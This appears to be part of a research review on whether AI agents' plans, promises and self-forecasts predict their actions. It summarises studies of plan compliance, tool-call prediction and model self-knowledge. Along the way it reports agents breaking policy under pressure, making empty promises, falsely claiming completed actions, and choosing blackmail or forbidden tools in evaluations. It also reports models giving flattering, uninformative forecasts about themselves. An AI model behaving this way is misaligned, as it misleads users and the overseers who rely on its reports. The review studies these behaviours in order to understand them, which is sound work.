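
The range of 22% to 45% in the paper's abstract excludes WebArena and Gemma-4's 12.1% on SWE-bench. With these included, the range is 12.1% to 67.9%. The WebArena figures call for some caution because the main text gives 65.6% to 69.1%, with average plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, and both ranges differ from the paper's table.

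Agents kept longer plans less often, which Oota and colleagues interpret as a sign that step-by-step agents drift from their plans as the plans get longer. But an all-or-nothing score falls with length even if the agent is equally reliable on every step, just as ten coin tosses are less likely to be all heads than five. In ten of the twelve rows, the observed score for 6–7 steps is within about seven points of the score expected from length alone. The exceptions are Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 on ALFWorld, where the score falls much more steeply. Those agents may have drifted, written longer plans for harder tasks, or run out of actions before finishing.

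The strict score also makes plans look less useful for forecasting than they might be. If an agent carries out each planned step with 80% probability, it will follow a six-step plan in full only 26% of the time, which is close to DeepSeek-V4's result on ALFWorld. A forecaster who expected each step to happen would still be right for 80% of the steps.

It isn't clear how accurate the matching program is. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed with each other on 71% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 against one person and 0.34 against the other. The program therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but all of this agreement was low, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. The check did not cover the separate matching rules for websites and code.

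Like compliance scores, these percentages should be compared with a base rate, which is how often a run without a plan matches a plan written for the same task. Without it, we can't tell whether the WebArena figures are high because agents follow their plans or because the websites offer only one sensible route.

Oota and colleagues compare task success with and without plans, which can't supply that base rate. DeepSeek-V4 solved 44% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48% with one, and 38.4% of SWE-bench tasks without a plan and 36.0% with one. Writing a plan made little difference to how often the agent succeeded. The agent may have mostly ignored the plan, or the plan may have described what it would have done anyway.

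### Mistakes in reading the plan

Some apparent gaps between plan and action come from the method used to read the plan. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other. Some models had to reason in writing, state a decision (fold, check, call or raise), and then output the action in a fixed format for the software. Wang compared the stated decision with the action in two ways.

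The first method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the decision. The second read the decision from a line the model had to mark with a fixed label.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Replies with a readable decision | Mismatch, labelled line | Replies with a readable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
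| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |

The first method made errors on free text because the models discussed several options before choosing. A sentence like "I could raise, but on balance folding is safer than a call" contains three possible decisions, and the last one mentioned is not the one chosen. The Gemini comparison is probably less confounded than the Haiku one. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that Haiku's two figures come from different sets of decisions, about 200 for the free text and about 1,900 for the labelled line, whereas Gemini's are consistent with a single set of runs.

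The free-text method was useless for DeepSeek-Reasoner because that model returns its reasoning in a separate field, which the method did not read. The labelled line gave a mismatch rate of 1.4%, but only 62% of replies contained that line, and the rate could have been different for the rest.

Oota and colleagues' matching program also works from free text, but its task is harder because it has to interpret several steps and find them among as many as 24 actions. It may have counted some plans as broken because it misread them. Coding agents that record their plan with a tool, as Codex does, avoid part of this problem because the plan is already a list, though a matching program still has to determine which actions fulfil each item.

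The model wrote each labelled line immediately before the action, in the same reply, with no new cards or bets in between. The low mismatch for these lines shows that a model rarely contradicts a decision it has just stated. It is not evidence about long plans, since a model's tenth action from now is much harder to forecast than the action it has just stated.

Wang also asked two of the models to write down, for each decision, the hand's estimated chance of winning, the "pot odds" (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), and a rule for combining them. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than five percentage points, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Under the rule, it should have raised, but it called because the hand was only marginally strong against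 several opponents.

A forecaster who worked out the action from Haiku's own numbers and rule would have been wrong in at least 11% of Haiku's decisions. One who waited for the labelled line would have been wrong far less often, so much of the predictive information appears only once the model has reached its conclusion. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the error rate from working out the action in the same way was 3%.

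In 99.5% of the cases where Haiku departed from its rule, it did something more cautious than the raise the rule prescribed. A forecaster who had seen Haiku play before could therefore assign a lower probability to a raise whenever the rule prescribed one. Here the written reasoning and the history together give a better forecast than either does alone.

Such a correction may become inaccurate when the prompt changes. When Wang changed a few sentences of the prompt to tell Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not second-guess it, the share of decisions that broke the rule in this way fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. A correction based on the earlier rate would then have been about twice as large as it should have been.

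### Commitments that every run makes

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, give an example of a statement that never varies and so can't improve a forecast. They asked agents how they would handle pressure to break company policy. They then gave each agent a multiple-choice scenario from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its answer. A separate model rated the strength of each agent's original commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the agent's final choice followed the rules.

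In all 5,760 runs, the agent's commitment to comply scored 4 or 5. Yet in the standard configuration, GLM-5.3-Flash broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma4-31B in 2.9%. Kang and colleagues point out that because every agent had promised to comply, the share that promised and then broke the rules is the same as the share that broke them. Someone who knows GLM's record would therefore put the risk at 6.2% both before and after reading its commitment. The uncertainty about each GLM run is about a third of a bit, and reading the commitment does not reduce it.

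GLM averaged 4.90 in the standard configuration, so about one run in ten received a 4 instead of a 5. Those runs might have broken the rules more often than the others, but the researchers counted a 4 and a 5 as the same commitment.

Gemma's behaviour also changed when its commitment did not. In the standard configuration, the agent's prompt described it as firmly committed to the rules and included memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure. Without this material, Gemma followed the rules in 91.2% of runs, down from 97.1%, but its commitment still scored at least 4 every time. An operator who only asked the agent about its intentions would have missed the change. GLM and DeepSeek behaved much the same with or without the material.

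The question was very general, and it is easy to agree in the abstract that policy matters more than pressure. Kang and colleagues suggest that a question about the specific scenario might get more varied answers, but they didn't test one. The same reasoning applies to plans. Nearly every coding agent might write "follow the project's guidelines", while fewer would write "leave the generated files alone even if a test fails". The second statement is more useful to a forecaster because only some runs would include it.

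Plans that vary little can add little to a forecast, because a plan can't add more information than there is uncertainty about the plan itself. In the study by Oota and colleagues, agents had to name one of four planning styles before writing the plan. On Mind2Web, Gemma-4 chose the "hierarchical" style, which divides a task into subgoals, for at least 1,047 of the 1,341 tasks. Its choice of style had an entropy of about 0.9 bits, compared with 2 bits if it had used all four equally often. Knowing the style could therefore improve a forecast of a later action by at most about 0.9 bits.

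### Promises an agent has no means to keep

A forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's reliability can sometimes still predict that it will break a promise. A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user sends another message. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. The agent may lack the right tool, as when it offers to email a summary but has no access to email. It may not be running when the time comes, or it may have no way to contact the colleague it says will call.

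Researchers sent 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar follow-ups to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about what happened between messages, 45.9% of their replies failed: 37.2% contained an empty promise, and 8.7% falsely claimed that the model had already done something, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was 4.4%, mostly because it declined requests or explained how the user could get the same result. However, it also judged the replies, including its own.

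The 45.9% figure probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use. The automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human reviewers read as a refusal or a request for more details. Counting all such cases as acceptable would lower the figure to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote more than half of the requests from templates, and these led to failures more often (51.7%) than requests taken from voice-assistant commands (26.2%) or customer support (12.0%).

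An agent with a scheduling tool can set a reminder, but it has to call the tool before its turn ends. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the open-weight models failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed for 1.2%. Once the agent has called the scheduler, the reminder no longer depends on what it does later, so the tool call is better evidence than the promise. The call isn't conclusive, because the agent may have entered the wrong time. Tang and colleagues checked only that it had called a suitable tool.

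In the same study, adding a short description of the agent's limits to the prompt reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when the agent had no tools, but hardly changed them when it had a scheduler. Such a description makes a model less likely to promise actions it cannot take, but apparently no more likely to use the tools it has.

A forecaster can apply the same check to a plan for a longer task. The available tools and permissions are part of the task, so they belong in the task-only baseline. If a coding agent plans to run tests that need a database, and its environment has no database, the baseline already implies that running the tests as planned will fail. The plan may still help forecast whether the agent will try. A forecaster should therefore give the attempt and its success separate probabilities.

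## Agents' forecasts of themselves against outside forecasts

An agent that writes a plan or makes a promise makes a claim about its own future behaviour. An observer who knows the task and how other agents handle it could perhaps have made the same claim. To check, researchers can ask the agent what it will do, ask an outside model the same question, and compare both answers with what the agent does. The agent's answer is called a self-forecast, whether or not it describes something the agent planned. If the agent predicts its behaviour more accurately than an equally capable outside model with the same information, it has some access to facts about itself that the outside model lacks.

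An agent can be bad at forecasting its own actions and still write informative plans. A written plan stays in the agent's context, so it can come true because the agent follows it. A self-forecast need not guide the action, and in the experiments below, the agent acts without seeing its forecast. For example, an agent that picks its route at random can't forecast the choice beforehand, but if it writes the choice into a plan and follows it, a reader of the plan can predict the route.

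### Predicting the next tool call

In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent predicts its own next tool call better than other models do, with the aim of starting calls early. They ran agents built on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, on 50 MuSiQue questions, which each take several searches to answer, and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

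Before each tool call, the software gave a forecaster the run so far, followed by a short scripted thought that the next step was to make the call. The forecaster therefore had to name a call without reasoning about it. The agent then reasoned as usual and made its real call. A forecast counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments matched the real call. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

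| Agent | Forecaster | MuSiQue | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 4.3 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Itself | 25.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | *Size trend extended to 4B* | *23.2* | *32.5* |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | 16.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Itself | 27.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | *Size trend extended to 4B* | *21.9* | *41.5* |

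Each agent beat the best outside model by about 11 points. But every outside model was smaller than the agent, so the comparison doesn't separate self-access from general ability. Among the outside models, accuracy rose with size. The rows in italics, which are not from the paper, assume that each doubling in size adds as many points as it did between the two smaller models. By that estimate, an outside model with 4 billion parameters would come within 2 to 6 points of the agent. The estimate is rough because it extends a trend from only two models, but it suggests that size alone could account for much of the advantage.

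The study lacks a control in which the outside forecaster is at least as capable as the agent. Its two models of the same size could have predicted each other's calls, and a much larger model would have been an even harder test. Small outside models were a reasonable choice for the engineering problem, because a company would use them to save time and memory, but they can't show whether the agent has any special information about itself.

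Ji and colleagues then trained the two agents both to solve tasks and to predict their own next calls. They fine-tuned each model on successful runs and on predicting the next call at each point in those runs. Next, they used reinforcement learning, alternating four updates that rewarded solving the task with eight that rewarded predicting the model's own next call. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 29.1% to 44.1% after fine-tuning and to 61.2% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 48.9% and then to 66.3%. Neither model became worse at its tasks.

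These gains are large, but they don't establish self-access either. The agents trained on examples from their own runs, which are behavioural history, and the outside models had no such training. Outside models can learn from such runs too, as Yu and colleagues' forecaster did from coding runs. Training may also have made the agents easier to predict, since the same weights produce both the forecasts and the actions. If untrained outside models also predicted the trained agents better than they predicted the original agents, part of the gain would come from the change in behaviour.

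Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar tools. After training on search questions, Qwen3-4B's self-forecasts on the airline tasks improved from 35.6% to 45.6%, although its success on those tasks fell from 21.6% to 17.6%. The drop in success probably doesn't explain the better forecasts, because Li and colleagues found that failed runs are usually harder to predict.

### Tools early, arguments late

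Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, examined when an agent's next tool call becomes predictable during its reasoning. Just after Qwen3-32B started reasoning, their software branched off a second stream from the same model and forced it to write a tool call immediately. The main stream kept reasoning, for about 2,000 tokens in one example, and then made the real call.

The early branch named the right tool 74.6% of the time on τ²-bench, 83.7% on BrowseComp, 98.3% on GAIA, 99.2% on BFCL and 99.6% on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure is the least informative, because the agent had only one tool. The GAIA agent had two, so a forecaster who always named the more common one might have done nearly as well. The τ²-bench agent had 30 tools across two domains, which makes 74.6% more impressive, but a task-only baseline would still help by showing how often other agents use the same tool at the same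 stage.

Predicting the arguments was harder. At the start of reasoning, the branch got them exactly right between 7.6% and 83.9% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was lowest on GAIA, but it rose to 61.0% when the researchers branched off after 80% of the reasoning, and to 97.5% at the end. So the GAIA agent's choice of tool was predictable almost at once, while details such as search terms emerged as it reasoned. By the end, though, the reasoning may have stated the search terms outright, and an outside model reading the same text might have done just as well.

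Using the early branch alone, Bai and colleagues replaced the agent's own model, Qwen3-32B, with an outside model, Qwen3-4B, as the forecaster. Exact agreement fell from 79.2% to 59.0% on τ²-bench, from 29.6% to 16.1% on HotpotQA and from 10.9% to 5.6% on GAIA. The agent's model has eight times as many parameters, so its advantage could again come from greater ability.

The self-forecasts included a useful measure of confidence. On GAIA, the model gave its predicted tool name an average probability of 0.90 when the forecast was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. A forecaster scored with a logarithmic rule could use these probabilities but would need to check them on each task, because on τ²-bench with reasoning turned off they were about 0.98 whether the forecast was right or wrong.

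The accuracy of an agent's forecast can depend heavily on how researchers ask for it. One newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, named the right tool only 4.5% of the time when it used its native format for tool calls. Nearly all of its answers were valid calls, but it tended to name the tool that would achieve the final goal instead of the one it would use next. For example, an agent that has to look up a booking before changing it might name the tool that changes bookings. A written plan can have the same fault if it states the goal but omits the next step.

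The other failure came from forcing an answer. On 11 turns of τ²-bench, the forced branch had to name a tool call but the agent made none, so all 11 forecasts were wrong. The researchers judged that the agent should have made nine of those calls.

### Forecasting tendencies across situations

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is designed around the comparisons that the tool-call experiments lack. It asks models to forecast how often they would do something across a range of situations, rather than what they would do next.

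The study used nine evaluations. Five measured exam accuracy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, choosing a wrong exam answer because it earned more points, and giving up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The other four were agentic. One tested whether an agent under pressure would use a forbidden tool, two came from a simulated airline help desk, and the last placed the agent in extreme scenarios where it could blackmail someone, leak documents or let someone die.

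The researchers measured a rate for each condition in each evaluation. In one evaluation, the conditions were exam subjects such as physics or law, and the rate was the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned. The researchers tested six small and medium-sized models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

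Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen forecasting methods. They chose each method's settings on one part of the data, fixed them, and then scored the forecasts once on held-out conditions. The blackmail scenarios had no development data, so they served as a test of settings chosen on other data. The researchers also wrote down 13 expected results before scoring the held-out forecasts. Nine turned out as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

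The score is the correlation between the forecast rates and the measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations. A forecast scores 1 if it follows every difference between conditions and 0 if it gives the same rate for every condition, even if that rate is close to the average.

| Information | Who or what the forecast comes from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
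| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
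| Other models' measured rates on the same conditions | Their average | +0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the target model about itself did not. When it could see the exact items, its forecasts were about as accurate when it was asked about AI agents in general as when it was asked about itself. The general question did better by 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.10). The other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

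Models also showed no advantage over other readers in forecasting from their own history. The outside analyst beat them by about 0.10 when it had the same record, though it may have been a better forecaster. To control for forecasting skill, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read both their own record and each other's. Forecasts from a model's own record had an average correlation of 0.24, against 0.25 for forecasts from another model's record.

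In another test, the researchers compared each model's item-based answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the answers had described the model that gave them in particular, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

Other models' measured behaviour gave the best forecasts by a wide margin. This is a form of task-only baseline, and it is hard to beat because it uses rates from the same conditions being forecast. A company could use it only if other models had already been through the same situations. The self-forecasts added little to it. After controlling for other models' behaviour, the plain self-report had a correlation of 0.04 with the remaining variation, which was not distinguishable from zero. The self-forecast from exact items had a correlation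 of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20), which explains about 1.4% of the remaining variance. Even that might not reflect self-knowledge, since the forecast could draw on features of an item that the other models' average misses.

### How much there was to know

A low correlation could mean that the forecasts were poor or that the measured rates were mostly noise. If a model gives way on 30% of questions in a subject, a measurement based on 20 questions will typically be off by about ten percentage points, an error that no forecaster can predict.

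The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeat measurements, calculated how well each pair correlated, and took the square root. A correlation of 0.64 between repeats, for instance, gives a ceiling of 0.8. They dropped cases where the correlation between repeats was below 0.5. In the median remaining case, self-forecasts from exact items reached 27% of the ceiling, while forecasts from other models' behaviour reached 69%.

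A self-forecast also can't reveal much if all models behave alike. The researchers estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.45 and *c* is 0.9, other models account for a quarter of the reliable variation and the specific share is 0.75.

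The estimated share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points. Failing to find self-knowledge in those two evaluations is therefore weak evidence that models lack it. The share was much higher for demographic bias (0.76) and for policy violations at the airline help desk (about 0.97). These figures are upper bounds, because some of what is specific to a model may be too irregular for any self-description to capture. They also depend on which other models are in the comparison.

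The airline evaluation therefore offered the best chance to detect self-knowledge, and it is also one of the closest to a real agent's work. The agent had to follow a policy of about 1,300 words while a simulated customer kept demanding something the policy forbade. The software let the agent break the policy, and the researchers counted any forbidden change to a booking as a violation. They also measured how often the agent passed the customer to a human. The table compares forecasts for the four agentic evaluations.

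| Forecast | Airline violations | Airline transfers | Forbidden tools | Blackmail and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact items, about itself | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| Exact items, about AI agents in general | −0.09 | +0.02 | +0.43 | +0.27 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | −0.09 | +0.38 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
| Conditions per model | 7 | 7 | 10 | 24 |

On both airline measures, asking a model about itself gave better forecasts than asking the general question, as we would expect if models had self-knowledge, but a gap of 0.20 could easily be chance. With seven conditions, the standard error of a single correlation is roughly 0.5. Averaging over 11 models would reduce it to about 0.15 if their errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because all the models faced the same tasks. Each rate is also noisy because it came from only eight conversations.

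The forecasters also had less information about the agentic tasks. They saw only the opening state, while the behaviour depended on a conversation of up to 40 steps. A model with good self-knowledge might still fail to predict how the customer would pressure it. The evidence against self-knowledge is therefore much stronger for short exchanges than for agents.

Trial runs were the best method for the blackmail scenarios. An auxiliary model wrote new scenarios from a general description, and the researchers ran the target model on them. The results correlated at 0.56 with the target model's behaviour in the real test, compared with 0.18 for its self-forecast. Trial runs did poorly on most other evaluations, and their correlation averaged 0.14 overall. They did worse on the blackmail scenarios when the auxiliary model could see the real test items, because it copied their format without recreating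 the pressure that led to the harmful choice.

### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself changed its forecasts, mostly by making them more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a general description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models given only the general description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

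Someone who knows that a model's answers run 15 points low can correct the bias by adding 15. The greater problem was that many models gave the same answer every time. In a check on the wording with the six smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the final question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about AI agents in general. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, self-reports from a general description were almost all zero. Such answers are as uninformative as the commitments in the study by Kang and colleagues, which every agent made.

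When asked what they would do, models seem to treat the question as one about their principles and state a policy, whereas they estimate a frequency when asked what AI agents do. More explicit wording made this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to zero when the description spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. Such answers make it hard to tell whether the model lacks the information or withholds it. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making admissions easier, including asking only how many behaviours on a list the model would carry out, but none worked across models.

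More capable models were not clearly better at this. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for self-reports was 0.02 higher in the three larger models than in the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest advantage.

### The case for self-access

The best-known evidence on the other side is from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Its questions were about a model's response to one specific prompt. For example, one question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. Another presented a choice and asked whether the model would pick the option that favours wealth. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

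Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a forecaster who always gave the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, the two should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well on new sets of prompts.

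| Model whose behaviour is forecast | Forecast by Llama 70B | Forecast by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Because the advantage ran in both directions, it can't come from one model being more capable. The tool-call studies needed this crossed design, in which each model predicts both itself and the other. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

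In a second experiment, the researchers further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself, using 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. They didn't train it on any questions about its new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its self-forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing its old behaviour.

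Binder and colleagues also found that trained models could not predict features of their longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, better than by always guessing the most common answer. Nor did models have an advantage in predicting themselves on a behaviour that matters more in practice, whether they would change an answer when the user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

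### Self-access or similarity

A sceptic can accept all these figures and attribute them to similarity between the predicting model and the predicted one. When a model is asked how it would respond to a prompt, it processes the prompt with the same weights that would produce the response. Another model with nearly the same weights would process the prompt in nearly the same way, so it should forecast the response nearly as well. On this account, Llama beats GPT-4o at predicting Llama's responses because it has the same weights as the model it is predicting, and it doesn't need to observe its own internal states to do so.

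The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't settle whether similarity alone explains a model's advantage in predicting itself, because the retrained model also resembles itself more than it resembles its earlier version. A better test would use forecasters with varying degrees of similarity to the target, including near-copies. If accuracy rises smoothly with similarity and the model itself fits that trend, similarity is enough to explain its accuracy. If the model does better than a near-copy that behaves almost identically, something else also contributes. The pairs reported above, such as Llama and GPT-4o, are too different for this test.

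Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Binder and colleagues count a fact as introspective if the model reports it and a stronger model with the same training data does not. They suggest that the model may simulate its own response internally and then work out the property it was asked about. A sceptic could agree that this happens but call it running the model rather than self-knowledge. The label matters less to a forecaster than whether a similar model could predict the agent equally well. If it could, the agent's own forecast would have no special status.

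Blandfort and Pawar found a hint that similarity plays a part. They showed models the exact items and asked them to forecast how another named model would do. On exam accuracy, the forecasts fitted the forecasting model's own behaviour (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading the item seems to have triggered the forecaster's own way of answering, which then influenced its forecast for the other model. However, this result came from the development data, and the self-advantage they saw on the same evaluation did not reappear in the held-out test.

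They also repeated the 2024 training with four newer models. Accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B, with smaller gains for Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. So models can be trained to predict how they will respond to one prompt, but the same models became hardly any better at describing their general tendencies. The average correlation for self-reports rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

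Training directly on general tendencies worked better, within narrow limits. The researchers trained models to forecast how often they would answer "yes" to questions of a given kind. They then tested the models' forecasts of how much more often they affirm a behaviour when affirming it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". In new categories, the correlation between Llama's forecasts of this gap and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so unless researchers measure it again, a model's forecasts may partly describe how it behaved before training. On the demographic-bias evaluation, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22, but forecasts of Llama based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from Llama becoming more like other models. The trained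 tool-calling agents need the same comparison with forecasts based on other models.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Models trained to predict their own behaviour can forecast simple features of a single response, and in 2024 they did so better than quite different models could. It is not yet known whether they would also outperform closely related models. A model's answers about its general tendencies have so far added very little to what an outsider could say.

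### What carries over to plans

A plan for a particular task falls between these two kinds of forecast. "I will open the date parser first" is about one situation, like the questions in the 2024 study, and the agent usually writes it after seeing the task. The correlation of 0.04 for general self-reports therefore does not estimate how well such a plan predicts the next action. But a plan may cover dozens of steps that depend on what the agent finds, and the 2024 models failed to predict themselves when the response was as long as a short story.

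Some lines in a plan are much closer to a general self-report. For example, "I will ask before deleting anything" describes how the agent will behave in circumstances that may never arise. The results on flattering bias are a reason to discount such lines, especially when they deny something that would reflect badly on the agent and the agent would write them on any task. The bias should have less effect on a line that names a file or a test, because that line makes no such claim about the agent's character.

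The timing results from *SPORK* suggest that a plan written after some investigation should reveal more about details than one written at the start. On GAIA, the model could nearly always name its next tool at the start of its reasoning, but rarely the exact call. On τ²-bench, it often got the exact call right at the start, so the benefit of waiting depends on the task. An observer who has read the same files and reasoning might still learn little new from the later plan.

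None of these studies shows what happens when a forecast remains in the agent's context. Qwen3-4B matched its own discarded forecast on about a quarter of its MuSiQue calls. If the software had left the forecast in the prompt, the agent might have matched it far more often, because it could have copied the predicted call. The forecasts would then have been more accurate without any improvement in the agent's self-knowledge.

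## Experiments that separate plan, habit and obvious path

To separate the three explanations, a researcher has to vary both the plan the forecaster reads and the plan the agent reads. If a forecaster does equally well with another agent's plan, the forecaster has learned about the task rather than this run. If an agent changes route when researchers replace its plan, it is responding to the text. The studies below, all from 2026, each test one or two parts of this design.

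### Choosing tasks with forks

Researchers can find forks by letting several agents attempt each task without a plan and looking for points where their runs diverge. A single exception is weak evidence of a fork, because even if agents take the usual route 90% of the time, four pilot runs will include at least one exception 34% of the time. Requiring the rarer route to appear in at least 6 of 20 pilot runs would wrongly admit such a point only about 1% of the time. Researchers should not reuse the pilot runs as test data, because they chose the forks based on how much those runs varied.

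Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, instead picked forks by inspecting the tasks for moments when an agent needed two pieces of information, such as a hotel's ratings and its prices, and could look up either one first without changing any records. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, 19 of 20 travel tasks had such a moment, but only 4 of 40 email and calendar tasks did. In the remaining tasks, one lookup depended on the other or already supplied everything the agent needed.

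An agent can take the same route in most runs even when two routes would work. With no plan, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the item labelled A first in 84.9% of runs on shop tasks. In a follow-up, A was the first entry in a list of the customer's orders and B the last. Reversing the list cut Luna's rate of choosing A from 96.7% to zero. The obvious path was apparently to start at the top of the list. A task-only forecaster therefore needs the task exactly as the agent receives it, including the order of any lists.

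### Collecting plans and runs

Suppose the experiment uses 40 tasks and three agents, with 20 planned runs per agent on each task. Ten of these supply the agent's history, and the other ten are for testing. Making only ten runs and using nine as the history for the tenth would save money, but it leaks the answer. If five of the ten runs took route A and five took route B, setting aside the tested run leaves four runs on its route and five on the other, so a forecaster could learn to predict the less common route.

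The history runs should include the same request for a plan as the test runs, since the request may change the agent's behaviour. The history forecaster receives the actions from those runs but not the plans.

The software should prompt the agent for its plan after it has read the task but before its first tool call, and store a copy that the agent cannot edit. A plan written later may just report what the agent has found. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked for plans just before an agent's second action in the simulated household ALFWorld, and told the agent to name objects and locations it had already observed. Such plans are more specific, but the comparison is fair only if every forecaster gets the same observations. An early prompt can still request the order of the steps and the name of any file or record the agent expects to use, because "investigate, then fix" does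 not identify the route the agent will take.

These experiments take thousands of runs, but many can stop soon after the fork. Li, Ning and Kong ended most of theirs at the first relevant lookup or after ten model responses, so they could collect 8,600 short runs as well as 1,080 complete ones.

### Fitting and scoring the forecasters

The four forecasters should use the same model and training procedure and differ only in their inputs. With 40 tasks, the researcher can train on 32 and test on the remaining 8, then rotate until every task has been in the test set once. For a test task, a forecaster may use other agents' choices and this agent's ten history runs as inputs, but no run from that task should influence how it learns to use them.

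Mehta and Datta split 80 household tasks into five groups in this way to test predictions of how much the presence of an earlier plan changed a model's internal activations. A forecaster that read the activations explained 85% of the variance on held-out tasks, while a baseline given only the number of actions since the plan explained 58%. However, they had used all 80 tasks to choose which layer of the network to read, so the held-out tasks were not completely new. Choosing the layer using only the training tasks would avoid this problem.

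At the start of each run, every forecaster gives probabilities for the next action, the third, the tenth, and the route at the fork, then updates them as the run proceeds. The researcher reports separate scores by how far ahead the forecast looks, because an overall average could hide a large gain on the first few actions. Mehta and Datta replayed the same actions and observations to Llama-3.1-70B with and without the exchange in which it had written its plan. The cosine distance between the activations in the two versions was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. This measure has several confounds, since removing the exchange also shortened the prompt, and the agent's later reasoning sometimes repeated parts of the plan in the version without the exchange. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead, so how fast a plan loses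 influence probably depends on the model.

To estimate the uncertainty in a score, the researcher should resample whole tasks rather than single runs, because runs on the same task are not independent.

### Swapping the plan the forecaster reads

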